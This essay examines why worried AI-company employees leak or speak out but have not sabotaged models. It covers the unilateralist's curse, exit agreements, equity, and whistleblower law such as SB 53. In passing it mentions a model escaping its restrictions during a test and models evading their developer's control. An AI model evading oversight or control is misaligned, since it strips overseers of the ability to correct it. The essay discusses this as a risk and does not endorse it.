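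Yudkowsky treats a short delay as nearly worthless because he expects everyone to die at the end of it anyway. Someone who thinks a treaty or a technical solution is within reach should value a month's delay more highly. In the autumn of 2026, when senators and chief executives were talking about a slowdown, an extra month could have been useful. But sabotage, if discovered, might have wrecked those talks, among other things.

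### What happens to the other worried people

On 10 April 2026 somebody attacked Sam Altman's home with an incendiary weapon. Nobody was hurt, and the police arrested a suspect. He was not an AI employee, but the reaction to the attack is the best available evidence of how violence in the name of AI safety affects people who share the attacker's fears.

Campaigners on AI risk condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home at once. In *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), the head of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". In *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI rejected all violence, intimidation and harassment. PauseAI also had to explain that the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there.

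Some people still blamed them despite the condemnations. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite", The Verge reported. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of the movement, told Fortune (2026) that extreme acts should surprise nobody when people like Yudkowsky keep insisting extinction is imminent. Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric", although he had used similar language himself for a decade, as Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* points out.

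The damage does not appear to have lasted. Within months, worried staff were getting a sympathetic hearing for "Pacing the Frontier" and Coxon's thread, which is evidence against the strongest fears of a backlash. But the attack gave the companies no reason to suspect their own safety staff, and sabotage by an employee would. Safety researchers need access to unreleased models to do their work, and managers who saw them as a threat could take it away. Even the October dismissals at OpenAI, which involved no accusation of sabotage, seem to have made colleagues afraid to raise concerns. If a company responded to sabotage by excluding its worried staff, the least worried people would be left to make the decisions.

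Sabotage by staff could also harm the developer. The US defence department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71*, the department's legal case centred on the risk of future sabotage. A judge temporarily blocked one of the two designations and wrote that the government had illegally branded the company a "potential adversary and saboteur" for disagreeing with it. One proven case of sabotage by Anthropic's staff would have made the department's argument much easier to defend.

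Yudkowsky also appeals to statistics showing that non-violent movements achieve their goals more often. The best-known research of this kind, Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works*, covers campaigns for independence or regime change, so it's unclear how much it applies to one engineer sabotaging a training run. Not everyone would recoil from such an act, either. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes people outside the AI safety community celebrating the attack on Altman's home while insiders rebuked it. But a worried employee mostly knows insiders, and as with the climate movement, the norms of a person's own group probably matter more than strangers' approval.

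These statements mostly concern violence against people, and deleting a file is not violence in the ordinary sense. But the protest group Stop AI counts damage to property as violence, and PauseAI rejects all illegal action. Explicit statements about sabotage are much rarer from people who have worked at a frontier developer.

### Believing that one's employer makes things safer

Many staff want their company to succeed, which gives them a reason not to damage its work. According to Coxon, whose account is summarised in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, they fear a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

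Goedecke explains why some of them care so much about who first builds an AI that can really improve itself. They expect that AI to outpace all the others and then stop rival research by hacking, persuasion or force. On this view, even a two-month delay could let a less careful rival win outright.

One Anthropic employee who works on capabilities wrote in an online discussion that the work lowers the risk of extinction on balance, but put the chance that it was a horrible mistake at about 25%. The employee also thought that similar work at other AI companies was probably quite bad for the world. This doubt doesn't favor sabotage, which would raise the risk if the employee is right. If the work is a mistake, the employee could stop contributing to it by resigning, without the other harm that sabotage would do.

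Other people give more weight to the benefits. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes Amodei as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, then stressing the 75 to 90 per cent chance that everything goes fine. An OpenAI employee wrote in another online discussion that a pause would deprive people of AI's benefits and let unused computing power pile up, so that progress might jump when the pause ended. But the employee also thought the chance of AI killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades was tiny, so this is hardly an example of someone who is terrified of AI but refrains from sabotage.

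The race argument gives a reason against sabotage only to staff who trust their own company more than the runner-up. In the example of the four developers, sabotaging the leader puts the next company in the lead. An OpenAI employee who thought Anthropic more careful might welcome that, and for them the argument would favour sabotage. But they could help Anthropic more simply by going to work there, as Leike did.

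### The unilateralist's curse

The best-known argument against drastic action on one's own judgement comes from a philosophy paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). It shows that when each member of a group can do something that affects everybody, and each acts on their own judgement, the thing will happen more often than it should, even if all the members want only the common good.

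A small model shows why. Let the true value of an action be V, which nobody knows. There are N people, and each of them forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error that averages zero. Each acts if the estimate is above zero. If V is negative, nobody should act, but one sufficiently large error is enough to make it happen. If each person independently has a probability p of making such an error, then the probability that at least one of them acts is

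1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each person independently has a 5% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 23% in a group of five, 64% in a group of twenty and more than 99% in a group of a hundred. The person who acts is also likely to be the one who has overestimated the benefits most. If errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the largest overestimate among a hundred people is on average about 2.5 standard deviations.

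*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares that curse to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (Freitas-Groff, 2017) gives an example in which five people can each release a dangerous technology. Even if four decide it is too dangerous, the fifth can still release it.

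Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. The EA Forum entry on the unilateralist's curse lists ways to follow it, such as deciding as a group, talking to the others before acting, or deferring to what they believe. An employee considering sabotage cannot realistically put it to a vote, but he can ask himself why none of his colleagues, who know what he knows, has done it already. If many of them have had the chance and held back, that is some evidence that sabotage is a bad idea, though weaker evidence if they held back only because they feared prison.

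People can disagree about how much risk is acceptable as well as how large it is, which makes private judgement even less reliable. Two informed colleagues could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether anyone was justified in stopping it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, discusses the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's name for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in return for continued AI development. Aaronson's own figure is 2%. Häggström doesn't give his, but he thinks the current risk is in double digits, far above what he would accept. He also warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because at 2% a time humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

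An employee could fairly answer that the company is the one acting alone. Each developer decides for itself whether to build the next system, and the most optimistic goes ahead, as the model predicts. Häggström makes a related complaint, that the companies are exposing eight billion people to this risk without democratic consent. This is probably a would-be saboteur's best moral argument, since removing a danger that nobody agreed to seems to need less permission than creating it. But it applies only if sabotage would remove the danger, and at a company with close rivals it would not, though a single saboteur would still be enough to harm other worried people.

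*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critique of the paper by Bostrom and his co-authors, points out that they concede the historical record does not clearly favour conformity. Freitas-Groff also suggests that people may already conform enough by instinct, so they may not need a principle telling them to.

By the same formula, if a hundred worried people had the necessary access and each had an independent 1% chance of deciding to commit sabotage, the chance of at least one doing so would be 63%. Refusal alone can therefore explain the lack of a case only if almost everybody would refuse or the group with access is much smaller. Near-unanimity is more likely than it would be if these people decided independently, because many of them know each other and have read the same authors. The same influences could also have produced several saboteurs at once if the group had come to favour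 sabotage.

### Saunders's principles

William Saunders spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams before he resigned. In his essay "Principles for the AGI Race" (2024), he imagines himself as a physicist on the Manhattan Project and asks how he could have kept his judgment sound there. He thinks he should follow rules that limit the damage if he is mistaken, rather than simply choosing whatever seems likely to have the best consequences, because his picture of the world may be wrong and the people around him may have corrupted his thinking.

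Saunders proposes eight principles. Decisions that risk disaster should have the broadest legitimate authority possible, and nobody should impose large risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. A calculated benefit 1.1 times the harm would not be enough, though ten times might be. Anyone in a race should know when to stop, keep checking whether the race is really close, ask how bad it would be if the other side won, and seriously try the alternatives. Power should not go to people who cannot be held accountable. People should also notice when they can no longer uphold their own principles, in which case Saunders thinks "the safest default option is to just leave".

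Saunders discusses sabotage in the essay as an alternative to racing, and mentions the wartime operations against heavy-water production in occupied Norway and the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme. He writes that something similar might be possible in AI, and that it might be better than a dangerous race if some party were behaving recklessly. But he would not condone it "today, or by any actor other than a government".

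His exclusion covers employees, but it isn't an absolute moral ban. He can imagine sabotage being the lesser evil, but he objects to private people carrying it out. He wrote in 2024, and a reader who thinks the companies have become more reckless since then could use the same essay to argue that a government should now consider sabotage. He addressed the first two principles to companies, but a lone employee planning sabotage would find them hard to satisfy. The employee would have access to the systems but no authority to sabotage them, and nobody independent could review the reasoning in advance without learning of the plan.

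Saunders followed his own advice. When OpenAI was drafting its rules for dangerous models, he and several colleagues pressed it to promise not to release a model rated High or Critical for risk unless the company could lower that risk. OpenAI agreed. Later he proposed other changes, felt that its leaders ignored him, and left.

Sabotage would also mean lying to colleagues every day and breaking promises made on joining the company. Prominent staff rarely seem to cite these obvious objections in public, perhaps because people who would never deceive their team see no need to explain why. It is therefore hard to know how much the objections influence them.

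### Which of these reasons apply to leaks

If staff reject sabotage for these reasons, we can check whether their behaviour towards leaks fits as well.

| Reason for rejecting sabotage | Force against leaking |
|---|---|
| Rivals will carry on | Weak, because a law that followed a leak could bind every developer |
| Backlash against worried staff | Moderate, because companies hunt for leakers but the public may take the leaker's side |
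| A careful company should stay ahead | Strong for technical secrets, weaker for evidence of bad conduct |
| Promises to the employer | Strong, but weaker if the company is hiding a danger |
| Danger of acting on one's own judgement | Strong for information that could do harm, weak for information that lets others judge |

The curse is an argument against some leaks, since nobody can take back a secret once it is out. EA Concepts, a glossary of ideas from the effective altruism movement, gives leaking information about weapons technologies as a leading example. Leaking a memo about rushed safety tests is different because it helps more people take part in the decision, whereas sabotage makes the decision for them. Saunders's demand for broad authority is also a reason to allow some disclosures. He criticises the secrecy that kept most of Congress from knowing about the Manhattan Project,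 and he supported legal protection for AI whistleblowers even where a company had broken no law.

A person who accepted all these reasons might tell a reporter about a cover-up but would not leak a model's design or damage the model. This is close to what staff have done. But fear of punishment would lead to much the same behavior, because the penalties for stealing secrets or damaging systems are heavier than those for talking to a reporter.

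### Convenient reasons, and the demand to speak out

A sceptic will notice that these reasons all let employees keep very good jobs. The essay on the If Anyone Builds It website says pay and a sense of futility only partly explain why staff carry on, and suggests that self-deception matters more. It also says that when outsiders ask researchers why they are building something so dangerous, they now answer that China would otherwise do it first, which isn't the reason they gave when OpenAI began.

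Researchers tell themselves that giving up their salaries would not help much, because others would take their place. Yudkowsky says this is true, "whether or not you consider it an excuse". But the argument shows only that one person's sabotage wouldn't save the world, not that helping to build the technology is justified. Companies use a similar, equally convenient argument when, as Axios describes, they ask for restraint across the whole field instead of stopping alone.

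A convenient reason can still be true, and most of these people would be right not to commit sabotage even if they had adopted their reason for the money. But the convenience makes their sincerity harder to judge. One test is whether they take less drastic actions that the same reasons allow. Speaking openly breaks no law and doesn't damage the company's work, so a person who rejects sabotage because they think only collective action can succeed should be keen to support it in public.

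In an online discussion in 2025, critics asked worried staff at AI companies to say publicly that they would prefer an international ban on the most dangerous systems to the current race, even while they kept working. The critics also wanted people in the AI safety community to praise staff who did this and to doubt the motives of those who stayed silent. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, agreed. He saw a large difference between telling politicians that AI is risky and begging them to shut down every company, including one's own. He thought that even a dozen respected people at one company could shift opinion there, and that if keeping the job required silence, it would be much better to leave and say why.

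A safety researcher at Google DeepMind disagreed. He thought a ban was politically unrealistic. He expected a public statement either to go unnoticed or to annoy the senior people he was trying to influence, and thought internal memos were more useful. He also didn't accept that silence was a sign of corruption, since a person might disagree with the policy. He said he would be shocked if more than about fifty employees, out of thousands, would make such a statement.

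Several employees answered the appeal by speaking up. One who works on capabilities at Anthropic called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless and supported a global halt lasting decades. This person would probably have quit if many staff at rival companies had agreed and been ready to act, but did not think they were. This is the futility argument applied to resignation. It also shows why public statements matter, since staff at different companies can't act together if they don't know how many of them agree.

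"Pacing the Frontier" has since provided some evidence, although its request was much weaker than a ban and the signers' bosses approved of it. Hubinger spoke more bluntly and kept his job. The DeepMind researcher seems to have been too pessimistic about how many people would speak out, but no one yet knows how many would ask for their own company to be shut down. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, according to Fortune (2026).

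Staff who stay silent may have good tactical reasons, but an outsider can't tell them apart from colleagues who just like the salary. The DeepMind researcher accepted this. He told his critics that they could treat his refusal to make the statement as grounds for suspicion, but that he still thought making it would do more harm than good.

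## The view that contracts, equity and fear of dismissal hold staff back

Worried employees may also hold back because they have a lot to lose. Their contracts limit what they may say, much of their wealth is in their employer's shares, and they could not easily replace the job. This view is unusually well documented because OpenAI put part of the threat in writing for about five years.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

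OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which they earn in stages. Employees of a public company can usually sell shares they have earned on any trading day. OpenAI is private, so its staff can normally sell only when the company arranges a sale, known as a tender offer. OpenAI could therefore put pressure on people who had already earned their shares by threatening to cancel the shares or by refusing to let them sell.

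The exit agreement that Vox described in May 2024 barred former OpenAI staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. According to the passage quoted in Willison (2024), even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach, and anyone who refused to sign it or broke its terms could lose all their vested equity. The secrecy helped keep the practice going, because people who had signed could not warn colleagues who left later.

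The company's rules allowed 60 days to sign, but in two cases Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven. When one person asked for another week, a representative repeated the deadline. Another, who asked for two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people signed. When one person refused and hired a lawyer, the company threatened instead to shut him out of future tender offers, which would have left him with shares worth a great deal on paper and no way to sell them. A California employment lawyer called the threat to cancel vested equity "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

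Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in 2024. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), he had nearly $2 million at stake, which he estimated was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He said he didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. The company eventually backed down.

Altman replied to the first Vox story in a post reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. But Vox then published incorporation papers from April 2023 that gave the company the power to take back vested equity. They carried Altman's signature, though that doesn't prove he had read the clauses. The papers also let OpenAI reduce the vested holdings of anyone it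 dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion".

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released people from existing clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). This exception probably matters most for senior people, who are more likely to have negotiated a mutual clause and who often know more. OpenAI did not formally give up control over tender offers, saying only that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price as others and that it expected this to continue.

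The agreements show that a threat to equity can keep people quiet for years even if the company never carries it out. They are much weaker evidence about sabotage, because they banned criticism and OpenAI presented them to departing staff, who were losing access to its systems.

### The complaint to the SEC

The next challenge concerned people who still worked at OpenAI. In June 2024 whistleblowers filed a formal complaint about the company with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and on 1 July they sent a letter to the agency's chairman. The letter was sent on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The whistleblowers asked the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage employees or investors from taking concerns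 to regulators. Grassley told Altman that the letter raised concerns about employment contracts as well as severance terms.

The law firm KKC's 2024 press release, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements*, calls the contracts illegal, but no regulator or court appears to have ruled on that. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had replied to the complaint. The Washington Post could not establish whether the SEC had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*), and no outcome seems to have become public since.

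The whistleblowers stayed anonymous even though OpenAI had withdrawn the threat to vested equity weeks earlier. Anonymity is common in such complaints, but it suggests they still expected speaking out to hurt their jobs or reputations.

### Current contracts and whistleblowing policies

In mid-2025 OpenAI was the only leading developer with a published whistleblowing policy, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* urged Anthropic to match it. Anthropic has since published one, and OpenAI then updated its own, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent a cease-and-desist letter to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, when it campaigned for internal reporting channels. The group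 did not name the company.

The most detailed independent comparison is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates nine developers' policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points. For five of the developers, the table shows the average score and the scores on the most relevant points.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the whole policy | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
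| States that secrecy and non-disparagement terms cannot block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Protects a person who goes to the press as a last resort | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Lets an anonymous reporter and the investigators write to each other | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Watches for retaliation for a year afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero can mean that the institute found no information, and Google's figures are based on its own answers to a questionnaire. The figures also describe written promises, and Meta has behaved more harshly than its average suggests. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, but Meta still enforces them. It obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.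 An engineer at Meta who feared an AI catastrophe could reasonably take the case as a warning, even though her book was not about that subject.

The zero for Anthropic in the third row matters because Anthropic supplied the most signatures to "Pacing the Frontier". Its staff have better protection than most if they report a danger internally, but the institute found no promise to protect them if that fails and they go to a newspaper.

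### Wealth before and after Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and made much of its workforce rich, at least on paper. The company had about 5,300 employees in September. An estimated 5,100 of them now own shares worth more than $1 million, some 2,800 more than $10 million and nearly 600 more than $100 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*.

Long-serving staff could sell some of their shares before that. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes a 2025 buyback in which current and former employees with at least two years' service could sell up to a fifth of their shares, with a limit of $2 million per person. By 2026 such deals at Anthropic totalled billions of dollars, though OpenAI's were larger, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking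 From SpaceX* (2026).

The listing limited share sales. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results (Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*). After that, most of them must set the number of shares, price and date of a sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days. The staged releases run well into 2027 and also cover former employees (Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*). The seven co-founders cannot sell most of their stock for a year (Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*).

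These rules have mixed effects on a frightened employee. Somebody who learns of a danger this week cannot sell his shares next week, so he loses money if publishing the news lowers the share price. But a person with $10 million in shares who sold a tenth on the first day has about $1 million before tax, enough to live on for years without a job. A listed company also no longer decides at each tender offer which of its former employees may sell. Staff at Anthropic should therefore become somewhat freer to speak as the restrictions lapse. If money is what holds them back, public criticism ought to increase during 2027.

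Equity can also restrain people who don't want the money for themselves. Anthropic employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged. A pledge of $1 million becomes $4 million, so a worried employee who planned to spend it on AI safety has an altruistic reason to want the share price to stay high.

It is harder to tell how much staff think about any of this. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that he was stressed about his locked-up equity because it was "this huge proportion of my net worth", but he suspected that most of his former colleagues didn't dwell on theirs.

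### Pressures outside the contract

Staff can fear dismissal without any special clause in their contracts, and an outsider can seldom prove why a company fired someone. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that everyone who remains takes a message from how hard retaliation is to prove. The dismissals of October 2026 probably reinforced that message.

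Losing a job is more serious for some people than for others. An engineer on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, usually has up to 60 days after the job ends to find another employer to sponsor them, change their status or leave the country. That gives visa holders at companies that recruit worldwide a strong reason for caution, although nobody outside the companies knows how many of the worried staff hold H-1Bs.

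Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an engineer who leaked from one might find the others unwilling to hire him. An engineer who only objected would have much less to fear, as Leike's move to Anthropic shows. The shortage of talent also limits the companies. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, says the companies are scared that staff will see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. Employees who are hard to replace have less reason to act in secret, because their open complaints have some influence.

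Loyalty to colleagues is harder to measure, but the letter demanding Altman's return, which more than nine-tenths of OpenAI's staff signed, gives an idea of its strength. Aschenbrenner says he refused to sign, and *OpenAI #8* lists the refusal first when summarising the events he believes led to his dismissal. The crisis had also put a planned sale of employees' shares in doubt, so staff had a financial reason to sign as well as loyalty.

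Talking privately with people who agree can also relieve some of the worry, and it can feel like doing something about the problem. After Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that his comments were "what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Another wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public and that this was good. Staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed his posts in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, and some began urging executives to pause. Many of them had evidently long shared his fear before then without telling anyone outside.

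Official reporting channels can have a similar effect. The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI's policy full marks for promising to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. An employee who has filed a report has followed the rules and has a reason to wait for the answer, but a company can train and release a model within those three months.

The institute counts having few public leaks as a sign of good practice, because it assumes the company is dealing with problems internally. But leaks would also be rare if staff were afraid. The institute's standard therefore includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but it records no such survey at any of the nine companies.

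### What former staff did once they were free

OpenAI's retreat in May 2024 allows a rough test of whether its non-disparagement agreements had been suppressing criticism. If they had, criticism should have increased once the company released people from them, and it did. "A Right to Warn" appeared within two weeks and the letter to the SEC within six. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them support part of Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, and their brief accused the company of abandoning its non-profit roots (Fortune (2025)). Fortune also reported that less than two weeks later several of the same people, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter against OpenAI's plan to put a for-profit business in charge. Some of the increase would probably have happened anyway, since several prominent safety researchers had just resigned and the press was paying attention.

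None of these people appears to have published an archive of internal documents. Their restraint doesn't count against the view that contracts and money hold staff back, even though they had been released from non-disparagement agreements or had been ready to forfeit a fortune. Someone released from a non-disparagement clause can call the company reckless, but a duty of confidentiality still stops him from publishing the memo that would show it. OpenAI lifted the non-disparagement clauses, but Kokotajlo has said that he remains under the confidentiality obligations he accepted when he joined, and that he took on no new ones when he left. The critics behaved as people would if such obligations still bound them.

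Former employees' behaviour isn't evidence for this view either, because someone who thought an archive useless or dangerous would have behaved the same way, as would someone who had never copied any documents. The comparison would be more informative if some former staff had no duty of confidentiality, but probably all of them have one.

The comparison fails for sabotage simply because former staff no longer have access to the models. The relevant cases are staff who had already decided to give up the money but had not yet left. Kokotajlo may be one, if he was already prepared during his last weeks at OpenAI to lose most of his family's wealth. Coxon may be another, since he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. Neither appears to have damaged anything. Equity can hardly explain that, though fear of prison could.

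### Why money might stop sabotage but not leaks

Equity has not kept staff from talking to reporters. Mills's article, which drew on at least two dozen sources, appeared five days after Anthropic's listing, when many of the company's employees had just become richer than ever and could sell only a tenth of their shares. Some of the sources worked elsewhere, and most of the conversations probably took place before trading began, but those at Anthropic knew the listing was coming.

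The same shares could still deter sabotage if staff thought they were much more likely to be caught for it than for leaking. Suppose, with invented figures, that an employee would lose $5 million in equity if discovered, and that the chance of discovery is 2% for a leak and 50% for sabotage. The expected loss is $100,000 for the leak and $2.5 million for the sabotage, so a person who cared strongly about the danger might accept the first and refuse the second. Equity can therefore explain why staff leak but don't sabotage only if they believe that sabotage is far easier to trace than a conversation with a journalist. They may well believe it, because fewer people have the access that sabotage requires. But a saboteur can also claim to have made a mistake, as the Beijing engineer did.

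A saboteur would also slightly lower the value of his own shares, even if nobody caught him. If the damage took 1% off Anthropic's value of around $1.5 trillion, shareholders would lose about $15 billion in total, and an employee with $10 million in shares would lose $100,000. He might be more troubled by the harm to his colleagues, many of whom have most of their savings in the company.

Equity should restrain staff less if they fear a catastrophe, because shares are worthless to someone who dies before he can sell them and spend the money. A 10% chance of disaster makes little difference, since nine-tenths of the expected value remains. At Kokotajlo's estimate of 70%, only three-tenths remains. Financial restraint should therefore work better on moderately worried staff than on those with the strongest motive for sabotage.

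If equity is an important restraint, the insiders who do cause damage should mostly have little of it. The few known cases fit that prediction. The accused at ByteDance was an intern, the Beijing engineer had been in his job for about eight months, and xAI blamed its February 2025 incident on a recent hire. But none of them acted out of fear of AI, and three cases are too few to establish a pattern. Newcomers may also be more careless or less well supervised.

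Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four-fifths of its present staff have been there for less than two years. Those in their first months may have no vested shares, though they would still lose their unvested shares if the company fired them. But a new employee who has already decided to resign will give those up anyway, so equity is no longer a reason for that person not to sabotage the models.

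## What the law protects and what it punishes

An employee who no longer cares about the money still faces legal risks. American law treats reports, leaks and sabotage very differently. An employee who reports a danger to the right official may have a claim against an employer who retaliates, but one who tells a reporter usually has no such claim, and the company can fire and sue them. Sabotage is a serious crime whatever the motive, and no whistleblower statute excuses it.

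### California's SB 53

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. They offered little protection to the signers of "A Right to Warn", because the risks they feared weren't illegal, as Sayidali and colleagues point out. SB 53, whose whistleblower sections took effect in January 2026, partly fills the gap. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, even one that breaks no law, and from using contracts to stop them from reporting it.

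The protection for reporting lawful dangers applies only to "covered employees". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines these as people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone or a theft of model weights that does damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, notes that a court could read this broadly enough to cover anyone who works on information security, or narrowly enough to cover only part of the safety team. On the narrow reading, a pretraining researcher like Coxon would probably not be covered. The staff closest to the training runs may therefore have the least protection if they report a danger.

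The danger must be "specific and substantial" and must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack directed by a person doesn't count, however large. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would also fall short, and worries that such a high and uncertain threshold will discourage reporting.

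Employees need not be right about the danger, but they need "reasonable cause to believe" that it exists. An evaluator who has watched a model escape its restrictions in a test could probably meet that standard. Someone like Hubinger, who thinks present models carry little risk and fears systems that nobody has built yet, would have more difficulty. A court might well find his fear reasonable but not specific.

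The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, lists who may receive the report: the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists are not on the list. LawAI thinks that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress either, so an employee who wrote to Casar instead of the attorney general might not be protected.

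An employee can sue if the company retaliates, for example by firing him. He has to show that his report more likely than not contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired him anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and has to consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from using their rights. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

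These rules on proof are probably the most useful part of SB 53, because employees can seldom prove what a manager was thinking. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, a trivial amount for a company that SB 53 counts as a large developer, which must have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company is more likely to worry about a lawsuit and the publicity around it.

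Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to each person who reports through it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Anyone covered may use the channel in good faith, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. According to LawAI, an employee with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel correctly and have no claim under this section of the law if the company identified and punished him. LawAI adds that companies could probably work out who sent many of the reports, and that SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid them to try.

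Employees outside the covered group have some protection under California's older whistleblower law if they report a violation, and SB 53 created new violations they can report. For example, a large developer may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and it must follow its own published safety framework. An engineer who thinks the developer has broken either rule can tell the authorities. These protections do not cover contractors, even though companies often use them to test models. A California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors from the whistleblower provisions among the late changes to the bill.

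Even a protected report may achieve little. In LawAI's view, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. A worried employee who wants something to happen therefore has a reason to go to a newspaper instead, despite the legal risk.

### Other states and the bill in Congress

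New York and Illinois also have frontier safety laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315. An early version of the RAISE Act contained a whistleblower clause, but the final version appears not to. Staff in New York can use the state's general whistleblower law, which is wider than California's because it includes contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois extended its general Whistleblower Act to similar dangers from January 2025, and neither state requires staff to estimate whether a danger might kill 50 people.

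The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill sponsored by Senator Grassley, would apply to the whole industry. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report federal violations, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a supervisor, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. An employee who won a case would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and other damages. No contract could waive these rights, and a company could not insist on private arbitration first.

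The security memo Aschenbrenner gave to board members is the sort of report the bill describes, but the brainstorming memo he shared with outside researchers is not, because they are not among the permitted recipients. A court applying the bill to his case would have to decide which memo led to his dismissal.

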